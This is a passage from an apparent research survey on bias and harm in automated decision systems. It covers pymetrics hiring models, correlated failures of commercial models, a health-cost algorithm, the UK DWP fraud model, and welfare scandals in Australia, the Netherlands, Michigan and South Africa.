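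The Jobindex study supports giving trained reviewers a way to look for alternatives and hiding information they shouldn't use. Its recruiters had both, so the results don't show which mattered. In an earlier experiment that Kaya and Bogers describe, gender bias disappeared for some professions when people chose from lists with equal numbers of men and women, but persisted where they had strong preferences.

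Other proposals have less evidence behind them. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend clear rules on when to override a system, feedback to reviewers on their own decisions, and regular monitoring of outcomes for bias. The professionals they interviewed also wanted guidance and feedback, but the experiment tested none of these measures. Scepticism alone may not help much. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research suggesting that even experienced recruiters who doubt AI may accept its inconsistent recommendations.

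Laboratory tasks omit many conditions that could make real reviewers more or less careful. Participants in the University of Washington experiment spent only about 25 minutes on it. Reviewers at work may take more care because they have to answer for their decisions, or less because they have already approved thousands of sound recommendations. The experiments also made bias frequent enough to measure in a short session, so they don't measure how well people catch rare errors after months of routine work.

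A reviewer's mistakes are also much easier to recognise in a laboratory than in practice. Glickman and Sharot knew exactly how many sets of faces were sad, but an employer rarely knows who would have been the best hire. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the EU's requirement for human oversight, argues that this makes it hard to prove that a machine has improperly influenced a reviewer, and that expert testimony is the only workable form of proof for now.

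## Measurements of systems in use

Researchers need the operator's records to measure how many people a working system affects, because laboratory experiments can't show this. Pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for large employers, gave Bommasani and colleagues data on 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under their agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but couldn't veto the results. No earlier study had followed the same applicants through one vendor's models at many employers.

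### Games instead of résumés

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning ability. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in that role from random profiles in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

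The models therefore scored people by how closely their game play resembled that of employees whom the employer had picked as examples. The researchers had no data on whether people who play like those employees also do the job well.

On average, 41.8% of applications got no recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections because each position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for anyone to read. That is plausible for most employers, but the researchers didn't see what the employers did next. Some employers received the results in three or five tiers instead of two. The figures that follow are about recommendations, and nobody knows how closely hiring matched them.

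### Adverse impact, one position at a time

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Under US guidance, a group faces adverse impact if its selection rate is below four fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. The ratio for Black applicants is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, so the totals do not show adverse impact by this standard. In an earlier published analysis of totals, researchers from pymetrics also found no cause for concern.

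But the guidance applies to each job separately, and gaps in opposite directions can cancel out when the jobs are pooled. Suppose a warehouse job's model recommends 60% of white applicants and 70% of Black applicants, while a finance job's model recommends 60% and 42%. If equal numbers of Black applicants apply for each job, 56% of them are recommended overall, which is 0.93 times the white rate. In the finance job alone, the ratio is 0.70. Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, quotes Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, as saying that the data show roughly this pattern.

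Bommasani and colleagues tested each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race:

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Hundreds of tests will produce some statistically significant gaps by chance, so these figures include a correction for the number of tests. Without it, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would be 17.6%. Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, occurring against women in 1.75% of positions and against men in 0.1%.

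The 82 positions received about 490 applications each from Black applicants, roughly three times as many as the other positions. This difference is partly an effect of the test, because a gap has to be very large to be statistically significant when few people apply. Some of the positions with fewer applicants probably have gaps that the test couldn't detect.

If the models had recommended Black applicants for those 82 positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have passed. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 of 115,317 applications. Grouping positions into broad occupations hid nearly all of this disparity. The combined ratios fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where they were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and that occupational group had no more than ten positions for either comparison.

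The models never received an applicant's race or name, and pymetrics says it tries to remove group differences from every model before use. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that training included a constraint for this purpose. In the interview with Smith, Bana guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, one game uses balloons to measure risk tolerance, and people who have lived in poverty may have good reason to be cautious. Bana added that the employees used as examples probably weren't a diverse group. The models may also have passed their fairness checks on one group of people and then been used on applicants who differed from that group. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

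About 60% of applicants gave no race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make them undercount adverse impact. That is right for the number of people and positions affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race differ from those who don't. They also applied a US standard to a worldwide pool of applicants, whose most common city was London. Even for a US job, adverse impact can lead to an investigation but doesn't by itself make the employer's conduct illegal.

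For comparison with human employers, Bommasani and colleagues cite an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent out 83,000 fictitious applications and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 10.6%, because the two studies used different tests and the fictitious applicants were equally qualified by design, while the real ones may have differed in ways that matter for the job. But the overall gaps are close. Applicants with Black names got about 9% fewer responses from employers, and Black applicants got about 10% fewer recommendations from pymetrics. On this evidence, replacing résumés with games neither clearly narrowed nor clearly widened the racial gap at the first stage of hiring.

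### Rejected by every model

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, these figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues also assumed independence in their baseline but used each position's actual rejection rate, so their baseline can be higher than this rough calculation. The observed rate was still above their baseline at every number of applications.

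Few of these people were scored by the same model twice. Employers shared 42 of the models, but hardly anyone applied to two employers that used the same one. The excess came mostly from different models that weighted the same game results in similar ways. Pymetrics reused those results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant at every client during that time.

The figure for ten applications is based on very few people. Of the applicants, 84% applied only once and only 522 applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 21 people. The figure for four applications is much more reliable, at roughly 3,600 out of 35,712. An applicant's positions may also have been with the same employer, since the average employer in the data was hiring for 11.

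Part of the excess over the baseline may come from applicants who were poor candidates for every job they applied for. People who find work also stop applying, so those who applied for many jobs probably include more people whom earlier models had rejected.

Bommasani and colleagues ran the same analysis on the data from Kline, Rose and Walters. The employers in that study used a mixture of human and automated screening, and those with automated screening probably bought it from different vendors. The results were close to those expected if employers made their decisions independently. Of the fictitious applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard from no employer, compared with an expected 33.3%. Of those with 15 applications, 1.9% heard from none, compared with an expected 1.6%. The researchers suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to screening by a single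 vendor.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because real employers often reject the same person for being less qualified, and Kline, Rose and Walters deliberately made their applicants equally appealing. Without differences in quality, decisions should look close to independent whoever makes them. Bommasani and colleagues also had to construct the repeat applicants, by treating résumés as one person's if they shared a name, race, sex and several other traits. Their result is good evidence that the 108 companies didn't all strongly penalise the same names or traits, but it doesn't measure how often those companies would reject the same real applicants.

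### Would more applications help?

A model always gives the same answer to the same game results, so researchers can find out what would have happened if someone had applied elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with 495 models, and obtained usable results for 939. Each of those applicants received recommendations from at least 52 models.

But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each applicant, they listed the models that the person had faced, then added every model that shared at least one applicant with those. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's list and counted how often every model drawn rejected the person.

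The chance of total rejection fell below 0.1% at 25 applications. If the models had made independent decisions, 10 would have been enough. Applicants need the extra 15 because the models resemble one another. Avoiding total rejection takes only one recommendation, which puts an application in front of a recruiter but guarantees nothing further.

The simulation gives better evidence of correlation between models than the raw rejection rates do, because its results don't depend on who kept applying. But it doesn't show whether the models make the same errors or correctly recognize the same weak candidates. Bana recommends that employers let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare, which would provide the missing evidence on applicant quality.

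### Commercial models that fail the same people

Similar failures occur among models from competing companies. The ecosystem study by Toups, Bommasani and colleagues used records of nine commercial models, three each for text, images and speech, from companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. According to *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the records covered 11 datasets and 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022. In every setting, the models all failed or all succeeded together more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

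The researchers also looked at what happened when a model improved. Suppose three models each misclassify 10% of people, and 4% are misclassified by all three. One company then cuts its model's error rate to 5%, but only by correcting people whom the other two models already got right. All three models still misclassify the same 4%. The real data showed a milder version of this. When Amazon's model for judging a text's sentiment became more accurate between 2020 and 2021, the improvement was disproportionately in cases that other models already handled correctly.

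One part of the study used existing assessments of 656 photographs of skin lesions by three models and two dermatologists. On darker skin, the models' results were more alike than the baseline, while on lighter skin they were slightly less alike. The dermatologists' results showed no such difference. This counts against the idea that the photographs of darker skin were simply harder for everyone, although two dermatologists are too few to represent the profession.

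The commercial results come from an earlier audit, whose researchers ran test datasets through the companies' systems. Toups acknowledges in Stanford HAI's summary that nobody outside the companies knows where the systems are used or who depends on them. The study therefore shows that shared failure occurs in commercial products, but it doesn't measure how many people, if any, these failures have harmed.

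### Spending as a stand-in for need

The best-known measurement in health care comes from a 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan. They examined an algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for programmes offering extra help with complex illnesses. The University of California says the algorithm affected care for millions of patients. At the hospital they studied, patients with scores in the top 3% were automatically identified for the programme, and doctors were prompted to consider patients with somewhat lower scores.

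The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, assuming that sicker people cost more. But among equally sick patients, the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

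Race was not an input, and the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. An auditor who compared its predictions with later spending would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in choosing to predict costs. Doctors had some say over who joined the programme, but they corrected only a small part of the bias.

The researchers took their findings to the developer, which repeated the analysis on a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients. Together they built a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. At equal scores, it cut the number of excess chronic illnesses among Black patients by 84%. That figure comes from running the new version on existing records, so it measures the change in rankings and doesn't show whether more Black patients received help.

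Within days of publication, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to tell UnitedHealth, the developer's parent company, to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm did not discriminate. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring hospitals and insurers with federal funding to take reasonable steps to find and reduce discrimination in tools that support decisions about care.

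The problem was unusually easy to repair because the hospitals' records already contained better measures of health than spending, and the developer only had to use them. In hiring, by contrast, pymetrics had no data on how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

### Welfare claims that a model picks for checking

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for people of working age, and an advance is an early payment to someone who can't wait for the first regular one. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model scores almost a million requests a year. Requests with high scores go to an official, who approves or refuses them.

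Outsiders first learned about disparities in the AI fraud detection system at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) through a freedom of information request. An internal analysis released to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, showed statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, Computer Weekly reported in *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. A parliamentary committee then concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. The department responded by promising to publish its analysis, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

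The published version, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers April 2024 to March 2025. It reports two ratios for each group. The first is how often the model referred the group's requests to an official, relative to a comparison group. The second is how often officials refused the requests the model had referred. The department counts a referral as correct if the official refused the request.

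| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The results for people aged 55 to 65 are the clearest sign of a fault. The model referred their requests nearly three times as often, and those referrals were correct just over half as often. For people over 65, the model referred requests 49 times as often and the referrals were correct 23% as often, but this group made up only 0.1% of the data.

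Officials refused referred requests from non-UK nationals about as often as those from UK nationals, which suggests that the model's referrals were equally well founded in both groups. But the model wrongly referred non-UK nationals' requests more than twice as often. Whether this is unfair depends on whether one compares the two groups among people the model flagged or among people who had done nothing wrong.

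DWP applies too lenient a test when it treats the results for couples as a good outcome because both ratios are below 1. The department doesn't publish the overall share of referrals that are correct. If officials refused 40% of referred requests from single people, they would refuse about 10% of those from couples, so about nine in ten referred couples would have done nothing that justified refusal. Groups can differ in this way even under a single standard of suspicion, if their risks are spread differently, but a fourfold difference deserves more attention than whether both ratios are below 1.

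The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model in use, but decided to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department tested, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered the optional questions about race, religion and other characteristics.

Some of the safeguards are better than those in most systems for which evidence exists. Officials don't see the risk score and don't know that a model referred the request. The requests they review also include a random sample of those the model classified as safe. This should reduce automation bias, and it gives the department data on fraud that the model misses. In this comparison, a request that the model flagged was 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as one chosen at random. Whether a referral counts as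 correct still depends on the official's judgment, so an official who is harsher towards one group would make the model look accurate for that group.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its entry in the government's public register of algorithms, states that humans make all payment decisions, but the fairness assessment mentions requests that are "approved automatically". People appear to make the refusals, while many approvals go through without them. The model's selection of people to investigate is unsupervised, because nobody reviews it before the investigation starts.

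The median delay for a legitimate claimant who was referred was only one day. Peter Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refusals. That is small next to the £0.8 billion the department paid out in advances in 2024–25 alone. The refusals come to about 2,300 a year, or roughly one for every 400 requests scored. Schofield added that the department's controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud indirectly.

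The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the model and closed the case in August 2026. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that classified information had satisfied it that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. This finding doesn't explain the ratio of 2.27. Pymetrics' models didn't use race either, and a welfare model can pick up nationality indirectly, for instance from the length of someone's work history in the country. Outsiders can't check for this because the department withholds the model's design.

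The department is now extending machine learning to claims already in payment. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026) reported a live test of a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Targeted reviews check whether a claim is accurate and can include people who have received the benefit for years.

A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with both models, since each sends cases to staff to check, not straight to fraud investigators. But the reply gave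 no figures, so it left the question about protected characteristics unanswered while the department is testing a second model.

### When automation helped

Automation did better in other measurements. In a 2018 paper, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced an automated job test for low-skilled service work. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer, and the more often managers overruled its recommendations, the worse their hires were. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which an algorithm found better and less traditional candidates, but also one in which people guided by algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people deciding alone. The effect evidently varies with the tool and how people use it.

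*Voice AI in Firms* (Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, 2025) reports the largest experiment, run with a recruitment company filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the pymetrics data.

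AI interviews led to 12% more job offers (from about 8.7% of applicants to 9.7%), 18% more people starting work and 17% more still in the job after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. The transcripts suggest that the AI interviews did better because they drew out more information relevant to the job. Among applicants who could choose, 78% chose the AI. But about 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems, and 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to a machine.

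Human recruiters read or listened to every interview and made every hiring decision, so the experiment supports automating the interviews but did not test automated rejection. The recruiters also gave more weight to a standardised test when an AI had conducted the interview.

In the researchers' survey of applicants, about 3% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a person. The survey measured how applicants felt they were treated, so it could detect a recruiter's rude question but not a model scoring thousands of similar people slightly too low, which an applicant wouldn't notice.

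## What inquiries and courts found about automated government decisions

Authorities in Australia, the Netherlands, the US state of Michigan and South Africa have used software to refuse or reclaim welfare payments on a very large scale. Courts or official reviews found serious fault with all four systems, though South Africa's government is appealing. The findings show in unusual detail how the decisions went wrong and why nobody stopped them sooner.

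Only the Dutch authority's system used machine learning. The other three systems followed fixed rules that a clerk could have applied by hand, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

### Robodebt in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services reclaimed supposedly overpaid benefits under a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, which they reported themselves. The tax office knew only what an employer had paid them over a longer period, often the whole year. The department's software divided that total equally among the fortnights and compared the result with the person's reports. If the averaged figure was higher and the person didn't disprove it, the department demanded money back.

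Suppose a woman works for half the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight, and is unemployed for the other half. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, assume that she can earn A$100 a fortnight before her benefit is reduced, and that it then falls by 50 cents for each further dollar. She reports her earnings correctly. Her annual income is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

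| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$50 | A$50 |
| Alleged overpayment | none | A$450 |

The false debt is 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, and the scheme's 10% penalty raises it to A$6,435. The same arithmetic implies that she was underpaid by A$50 in each fortnight she worked, but she wasn't claiming then, so nothing offsets the debt. Even three fortnights of work in the year would produce a false debt of about A$1,500.

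Such people were common. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher, analysed government data for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme. He found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income, and that many people received benefits for only part of a year, according to ANU's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he adds that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

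Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax and benefit records only prompted a review. Compliance officers took the roughly 20,000 most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt removed that step. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), recipients had to explain mismatches from up to five years earlier online, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Department staff deliberately left their phone number off the letters to recipients so that people would have to respond online.

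In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach put the scheme's unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. The judge also referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts, and the latest settlement covers people who became mentally ill after such a death.

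In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging. From late 2016 the press reported plainly wrong debts, and members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The Department of Human Services corrected those individual cases but continued the scheme. In 2018 the Department of Social Services received a law firm's draft advice that the method was not permissible, but did not have it finalised or act on it. The government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone in November 2019, about five years after the first legal advice.

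The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government and was meant to catch such problems, reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The Commission cleared four other people. It referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

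The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. By then the government had refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. The commission also uncovered documents about what officials had known, which led claimants to reopen that settlement. On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach approved an additional settlement of up to A$548.5 million. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, up to A$60 million for distributing it and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs. The last payments are due by July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

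Ministers expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead it cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The cancelled debts and the two settlements add up to almost exactly that amount. If the total was calculated this way, most of it is money the government was never entitled to, and the true extra cost is much smaller. That cost would still include the settlements, the royal commission's budget of about A$30 million (APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024), and pay for the many temporary staff the department hired when the online system failed.

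### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents who claim it an allowance towards childcare costs in advance, and checks the claims later. From 2013 the authority used a machine learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. The model was trained on earlier applications that staff had classed as correct or incorrect. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and found this unlawful and discriminatory.

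O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, writes that the system penalised dual nationality and low incomes. The regulator's findings differed slightly on nationality. The model distinguished Dutch applicants from non-Dutch ones, while the tax authority had unlawfully kept data on the second nationalities of about 1.4 million people in its other records. Staff also used nationality when they searched for organised fraud, so the discrimination wasn't confined to the model.

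The authority never fully automated the process. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they were not told why a score was high. The authority also did not consider whether its demands were proportionate. If parents couldn't document part of their costs, it reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A family that received €10,000 towards a childcare bill of €12,000, but could prove that it had paid only €11,500, could have to repay the full €10,000. Staff also often treated large debts as a sign of serious fault and refused affordable repayment plans.

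The scandal harmed tens of thousands of families and left many deeply in debt. It isn't clear how many of them came to the authority's attention through the model. Some of the best-known cases began when investigators suspected a childminding agency and stopped payments to all its customers. The scandal is therefore strong evidence that the model discriminated, but weaker evidence that it caused most of the financial ruin.

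In 2017 a tax authority lawyer advised the agency to compensate one group of parents, and the National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of 232 families in the same affair. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry's December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021.

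The state promised each recognised victim at least €30,000 in compensation, and assesses larger losses individually. By 2025 about 70,000 parents had applied, the state had recognised more than 40,000 as victims, and thousands of families were still waiting for a decision on their full losses. The expected cost had grown from about half a billion euros in 2020 to many times that.

### Michigan's MiDAS

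In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which had cost about $47 million. MiDAS compared what unemployed people had told the agency with what employers reported. When the two differed, it sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire asking, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. MiDAS could automatically find people guilty of fraud if they gave certain answers or didn't reply within ten days. It used fixed rules, not machine learning. According to claimants' lawsuits, MiDAS sometimes spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks, the same mistake as in Robodebt.

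Fraud means deliberate deception, so agency staff would normally have had to consider what the person knew and intended, but for most of these findings nobody did. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when they found work. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, plus repayment and interest, and the agency could collect it from wages and tax refunds. Some people first learned of the accusation when the agency took their money.

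The agency later reviewed its findings. In an early batch of 22,427 fraud findings made without human involvement, it reversed 93%. Robert Charette, writing in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, gave the results of the wider review:

| How the agency had found fraud | Findings reviewed | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

By these figures, the agency wrongly accused people of fraud about 44,000 times. A reversal meant there was no proof of fraud, though some of the people had still received too much money. The table doesn't show exactly how much difference human involvement made, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. But the 44% error rate suggests that staff who started from the system's accusation were a poor safeguard, which is consistent with the experiments on human reviewers.

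The automatic findings continued for 22 months. Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fraud findings without human involvement that August. It then reviewed the old cases over about two years and refunded roughly $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people could sue the state for damages for violating their due process rights under the state constitution. The state settled that case for $20 million a few months later, nine years after MiDAS went live. The direct cost was far lower than in Australia or the Netherlands, partly because many people who had lost homes or gone bankrupt were not compensated for those losses.

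### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for adults without the means to support themselves. It now pays R370 a month. The social security agency checks each applicant against government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and asks banks how much money was deposited in the applicant's account. It refuses the grant for any month in which deposits exceed R624. This too is a fixed rule. It counts every deposit as income, even a loan or money held for a relative, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

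From April 2022 people could apply for this grant only online, whereas applicants for other grants can get help from staff at an office. They could appeal, but only with evidence they had included in the application. Someone whom the databases wrongly listed as employed therefore had no way to prove the mistake.

In the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Twala found that these rules unlawfully excluded eligible people. Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date. The social security agency had called the bank check a "blunt instrument" in its own reports. The judge concluded that the government kept using the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. He struck down both kinds of check and the ban on new evidence, and ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices.

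Nobody knows exactly how many people the system wrongly refused. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes below the limit, while at most 10.5 million received the grant. A 2021 report by university researchers and Treasury staff, which the applicants cited in court, suggested that the checks falsely rejected about 35% of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million people. This rough estimate was based on the age of the unemployment data and predates the 2022 rules. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the organisations that brought the case put the databases' error rate at 33% at the appeal hearing and said that 99% of claimants' appeals failed.

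Gaffley attributes a drastic fall in successful applications to the new digital process, but the judgment's figures show that almost the whole drop between March and April 2022 came from fewer people applying. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, while applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the approval rate was 69% in both months. People may not have applied because they couldn't do so online, or because the income limit had just fallen from R595 to R350. Refusals did become more common later. A year on, the approval rate was 59%, even though the limit had risen to R624. An audit of the automated checks alone would have missed the people who didn't apply.

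The Treasury argued that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud, that no other test of income is as reliable, and that a broader appeal process could correct mistakes. Its point about scale is reasonable, since officials could hardly interview millions of people every month. But the government had defended the checks for years without offering a broader appeal, and it conceded the need for one only in court, three years after the 2021 report's warning of mass false rejections.

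The government has appealed, which suspends the High Court's order, so the automated checks continue. It can also extend digital processing in the meantime (Daily Maverick, 2026). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the Treasury told the judges expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, and that the judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills. The court had not given judgment three months later, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

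So far the system has saved the government money. The grant's budget fell from R44 billion to R36 billion in 2023–24 and to R33.6 billion the year after. The main drawback for the government is that it can't finalise the policy meant to replace the grant, which about 8 million people receive, until it knows whether the rules are lawful.

### How much was the software's fault?

Defenders of automation can reply, with a lot of truth, that bad law and policy caused the harm and the software merely carried them out. Averaging was unlawful whether a person or a computer did it. The first of the four versions of Robodebt listed by Services Australia was a manual process, and it also used averaging to create debts when people didn't respond. Dutch officials and judges chose to reclaim whole allowances. In South Africa, Judge Twala's main complaint was that the government wanted to pay fewer people.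 Better software applying the same rules would have produced the same unlawful decisions.

But the reply explains why each decision was wrong better than why there were so many wrong ones. Australia's compliance officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year. In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notices a week. It had identified 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years, or about 289,000 a year, so officers had been examining only about one in fourteen. They had chosen the most suspicious files, which probably contained most of the money people really owed.

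Cheap processing also makes weak cases worth pursuing. Suppose one in ten of the remaining mismatches hides a real debt of A$1,000, and a proper review costs A$300. The expected recovery is A$100 per file, so a review would lose money. If software can send a demand at a cost of A$1, pursuing the same file becomes profitable, even though nine out of ten recipients owe nothing. Some of those nine will pay anyway, which makes the policy look even more profitable. The royal commission found that minimising human involvement was critical to the savings the government had promised. If the government had needed to pay for a proper check of each file, it probably would not have attempted Robodebt on this scale.

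Automated decisions caused harm faster than the institutions that might have stopped it could respond. By 27 January 2017, less than five months after the full launch, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people. The Ombudsman didn't report until April. Tribunals were no faster, since each could decide only the case in front of it. In Michigan, the system had been making automatic findings for a year and a half before claimants brought their federal lawsuit.

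The third change was that the burden of proof moved to the person. Robodebt made people in Australia establish that they had no debt, whereas previously a compliance officer had to establish that they did. Not replying counted against them. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. The rest may have moved house, not understood the letter or never seen it, and the department could treat all of them as debtors. MiDAS went further and treated not replying as evidence of fraud. In South Africa applicants had to overcome a wrong record but weren't allowed to submit evidence against it.

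An agency doesn't need software to make people prove their innocence either. In the Dutch case, parents had to prove theirs to human officials. But a process without staff needs some rule for what happens when nobody answers, and the easiest rule for the agency is to assume that it is right. That rule also hides the error rate, because people who don't respond give the agency no evidence that its decision was wrong, and managers can easily mistake their silence for agreement.

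Automation therefore multiplied the problem more than it caused it. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system", and summarises the commission's message on automation as a call for a human in the loop. The scheme's history suggests that a human would have helped only if they had time to make enquiries and authority to drop the debt. A clerk who only checked the averaging would have approved every false debt, because the arithmetic was correct.

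### When thousands of decisions fall together

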